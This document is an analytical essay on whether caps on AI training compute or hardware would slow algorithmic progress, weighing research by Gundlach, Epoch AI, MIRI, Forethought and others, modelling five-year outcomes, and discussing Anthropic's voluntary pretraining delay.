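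The scenario has a hardware cap, but it is very loose. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a rule that limits the production of computing power to fourfold growth a year. The American limit in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, that many chips could perform about 6 × 10^31 FLOP in a year and would reach MIRI's proposed cap in half a second.

### The argument that progress would slow

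Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, whether the cause is regulation, energy or the supply of chips. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most past gains in training efficiency grew with compute.
2. Under a cap, these gains stop growing.
3. Some innovations show their value only in large runs, so researchers under a cap would miss them.
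4. Algorithmic progress therefore slows.

The claim that most gains grew with compute depends heavily on the transformer and on which innovations one counts. The 88 per cent share that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes excludes better training data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that data account for most of the progress. Data gains are also large in small models. In the experiment with seven corpora, better data produced a twelvefold gain at only 10^19 FLOP.

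Gundlach and colleagues also estimate the total gain for very small runs, based partly on rough figures from other studies. They multiply their measured 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM by 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for data and about 1.6 for tokenizers, which gives 76-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. This may be too high, since their own experiments show that separate gains often don't multiply. But it suggests that even developers with tiny budgets made considerable progress, although much of it came from the one-time switch to the transformer.

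A cap stops gains from growing, but developers keep the gains they have already reached at the capped size. The leverage formula of Tian and colleagues, when extrapolated, implies that a mixture-of-experts model with 3.1 per cent of its experts active has a gain of about 12 at 10^24 FLOP and would have about 24 at 10^27 FLOP. A developer whose runs had to shrink from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP would lose half of this gain, as well as 99.9 per cent of the compute.

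Under a cap on training compute, the gains from past discoveries would stop growing, but researchers wouldn't necessarily make fewer new discoveries. For example, ever larger models of an unchanged design pull ahead of LSTMs by 63 per cent a year. That growth would fall to zero under a cap, but it involves no new discoveries even without one. Anyone predicting how fast capped developers will improve should therefore leave it out of the historical rate, which lowers the forecast.

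Only the third step concerns research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even reduce performance in small runs and improve it in large ones, so researchers limited to small runs might reject it. But under a per-run cap, developers who obey the law would lose nothing by rejecting a method that helps only above the cap, unless the cap is later raised.

The loss would be greater for methods that researchers first notice in large models and then transfer to small ones. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be such a method, since DeepSeek's smaller model learned much more from the larger R1's written solutions than from its own attempts. If nobody could train a larger model, smaller ones could learn only from the large models that already exist, and only if the law allowed it.

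A cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run would probably slow the discovery of new algorithms only a little. Most known innovations were found with far less compute. About half of the 36 in Barnett's catalogue took no more compute to find than it took to train GPT-2, and the cap would allow single experiments 500 times as large as that. Researchers could also test a method at every size from 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP to see whether its gain rises with scale.

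A strict hardware cap would slow algorithmic progress more than a cap on single training runs. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, enough for a hundred projects of GPT-2's size. That is plenty for one academic group but very little for a field whose published experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, and a limit of sixteen chips rules out most work on how to train with thousands of them. The evidence that discoveries take little compute is therefore a good objection to the third step if the law caps single runs, but a weak one if it takes away most researchers' chips.

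### A model in which capability stagnates

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from September 2026 by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers, expresses the case for slowing as a formula. Forecasts usually assume that

C = A · T

where C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Algorithms that are twice as good are then worth twice the compute at any scale. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which algorithms need compute to be useful:

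C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. The two formulas agree while A is below T. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² even if algorithms improve. The numbers below are invented.

| Algorithms A | Compute T | Capability by the usual formula | Capability by the extreme formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
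| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Between the second and third rows, researchers make the algorithms ten times better while compute stays fixed. Capability rises tenfold under the usual formula and does not change under the extreme one. In the last row compute also rises tenfold, and under the extreme formula capability rises a hundredfold because the improved algorithms can now be used. If the extreme formula is right, research under a cap would accumulate without raising capability, which would then jump if someone lifted or broke the cap.

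The formula is an illustration with no fitted numbers. A and T have no common unit, so it can't be used to determine whether present algorithms are already better than a run of 10^24 FLOP can exploit. Real gains also don't stop at a sharp limit. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was already about sevenfold at 10^16 FLOP and rose smoothly from there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* states that Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that the usual formula is wrong, but their small LSTM runs don't support a conclusion that strong.

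The same paper examines whether AI systems could keep accelerating research without any growth in compute or human labour. In its simplified model, they could if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. The paper estimates an increase of about 9 per cent per point, based on the productivity gains that Anthropic's engineers reported. It describes even that estimate as too high, but predicts that the figure will rise. The 15 per cent threshold assumes the usual formula. Under the extreme formula, if algorithms had already outgrown the available compute, better algorithms would not produce more capable AI researchers, and the feedback would stop.

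### Research under scarcity

The paper suggests that past methods favour large runs only because developers expected their runs to grow. If so, capability might not stagnate under a cap on training compute. The paper describes a hypothetical world in which researchers know exactly which architectures would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use them efficiently. One possible reason we don't live in that world is that researchers short of compute would have no incentive to look for such architectures and no way to test them.

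By the same reasoning, researchers under a lasting cap would look for methods that make better use of small runs. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the direction of research depends on which resources are scarce. Progress under a cap could then be faster than past progress at fixed compute.

There are some signs that such methods exist, including the recursive models of Chen and colleagues and nanochat's roughly hundredfold saving over GPT-2. Developers who want models that are cheap to run already have a commercial reason to improve small ones.

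But academic researchers have always worked with small budgets, so the field has not entirely neglected small runs. Only two of the 19 changes that Zhao and colleagues tested brought a reliable improvement, so capped developers would probably gain little from small architectural changes and more from work on training data and reinforcement learning. Nobody has observed what the largest companies would achieve if they all had to concentrate on small runs for years.

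### Five years under a per-run cap

Suppose a per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP lasts five years. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, the best model under the cap will end the period performing as if it had 3^5 = 243 times as much compute. If it falls 1.57-fold a year, the multiple is 1.57^5, or about 9.5. The table also includes a rate of 13 per cent a year, which the small, nearly scale-invariant changes in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction would give without any progress in data or later training stages.

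| Yearly saving | Gain after five years | Compute that would match the capped run with today's methods (FLOP) | H100s that could do the work of 16 today | Years until a capped run matches one of 10^27 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 243 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 0.07 | 6 |
| 1.57-fold | 9.5 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 1.13-fold | 1.8 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9 | 57 |

At the threefold rate, the cap would delay a model like GPT-6 Astra by about six years. By the fifth year, a small fraction of one H100 could do what 16 do now. Consumer graphics cards can do that much, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers to enforce the same limit. At the 1.57-fold rate, inspectors would still be looking for machines with specialised chips in the fifth year.

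Neither rate is a forecast of progress under the cap. The threefold rate comes from past models whose training runs grew every year, so it probably includes some gains that capped developers would not get. The 1.57-fold rate avoids this problem because it comes from comparing recipes and corpora at equal compute, but the largest runs in that comparison used 100,000 times less compute than the cap allows. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and text generated by other models, and developers designed the later recipes for larger runs.

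Both rates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. METR estimates that AI has since sped up progress at Anthropic, and a per-run cap would not stop existing AI systems from doing research. Redirecting research towards small runs could also speed up progress. A ban on research, or a shortage of chips for experiments, could slow it below either rate.

The 15 years in the second row is at the low end of a guess by a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement. The commenter favours a version of the plan that heavily restricts the supply of compute and lets algorithmic progress continue at a slower pace, and thinks this would by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. The comment gives no calculation and concerns a hardware cap, so the agreement is not independent support for the 1.57-fold rate.

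### Whether to restrict research as well

In the Forethought piece, Tillman draws two policy conclusions from scale dependence. If a law limits training compute, there is less need to restrict algorithmic research, because progress at fixed compute is slower than the threefold rate. If training compute keeps growing, attempts to slow algorithmic progress are less likely to work. Tillman considers scale dependence moderate evidence for the second conclusion. Both conclusions hold only if future innovations favour large training runs, as past ones did, and Tillman acknowledges that the evidence for this is inconclusive in reinforcement learning.

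The second conclusion follows because large gains are easy to notice. Tillman imagines a 2026 in which nobody has invented the transformer. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold for a well-built one, so researchers with enough compute could hardly miss it. Larger runs would also make it worthwhile to look for new kinds of improvement, which nobody has a reason to do today.

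This is a problem for AI 2040, but it would be a bigger one if the plan relied on nobody finding better algorithms. As Davidson describes it, the deal lets researchers find and publish them but controls which ones companies use. An obvious hundredfold gain would not defeat such a rule by itself, but it would give every party a strong incentive to break the rule, and publication would make that easier.

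Scher and colleagues at MIRI make the opposing case for restricting research. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that capabilities can still improve through algorithms if governments limit only compute. One of their reasons is the threefold yearly saving in compute, which would shrink the clusters that inspectors need to monitor by the same factor. As Tillman says, scale dependence weakens this reason, but a saving of 1.57-fold a year would still compound to about 90-fold in ten years.

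They also worry about sudden jumps, citing Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. Extrapolating the LSTM experiment to 10^22 FLOP gives a factor of about 340, or more than five years of progress at the threefold rate. If that is even roughly right, scale dependence makes this worry more serious, because a new method of the same kind could bring a huge gain to runs just below the cap even if average progress had been slow.

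Their remaining reason is that a different approach to AI might need far less compute than deep learning does. Measurements of language models provide no evidence about how likely this is. A commenter on the AI 2040 announcement argues more forcefully that researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware if they can still communicate freely. Another commenter replies that most algorithmic progress depends on compute, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find such an algorithm. The second commenter is extending a pattern from language models to methods that may not resemble them.

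The use of AI to do AI research is another reason to monitor more than compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that very rapid software progress would soon make compute thresholds outdated, and suggests that governments also monitor companies' research. Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, wanted their proposed agreement in force before AI could automate much of AI development, because such research could make up for restrictions on hardware. METR's estimate suggests that this automation has already begun.

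Davidson's objection to AI 2040 is that if its deal failed, AI could then improve itself much faster than it would have without a deal. In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the deal holds software back. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute would make a runaway improvement of AI by AI about five times faster. By that estimate, the process would be 25 times faster than without the deal if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A process that would have taken a year might take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

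The extreme formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies the same danger when algorithms are the scarcer resource. Releasing a stock of unused algorithms then raises capability immediately, up to a limit that rises with compute. Under MIRI's draft, however, unused algorithms would have little compute to run on, at least until a country that left the agreement had gathered enough chips.

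Davidson instead suggests first halting the construction of data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Forethought acknowledges two serious drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that reason in ways people can't read, and new software is likely to leak to secret projects. One partial remedy is to favour algorithms that work well only with a lot of compute, because a secret project with few chips would gain little from stealing them. Davidson leans towards this order mainly because governments could add compute later, whereas few would agree to destroy data centres they had built.

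A cap on training compute would slow algorithmic progress more if that progress depends more on scale. If capability stagnates at fixed compute, halting hardware growth would soon stop progress almost completely, and governments that wanted some progress would have to build more chips. If progress at fixed compute stays near the 1.57-fold rate or above, governments would still have to slow software progress by other means.

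### A voluntary delay

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run resembles a temporary per-run cap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay postpones the use of gains that need a very large run, but it does little to prevent Anthropic from finding new ones, because research at smaller scale continues. Amodei also said that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which briefly limits AI labour instead of compute.

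In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week training pause at one company would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate comes from a model rather than from observation, and six weeks is far too short to show whether research would change direction under a lasting cap.
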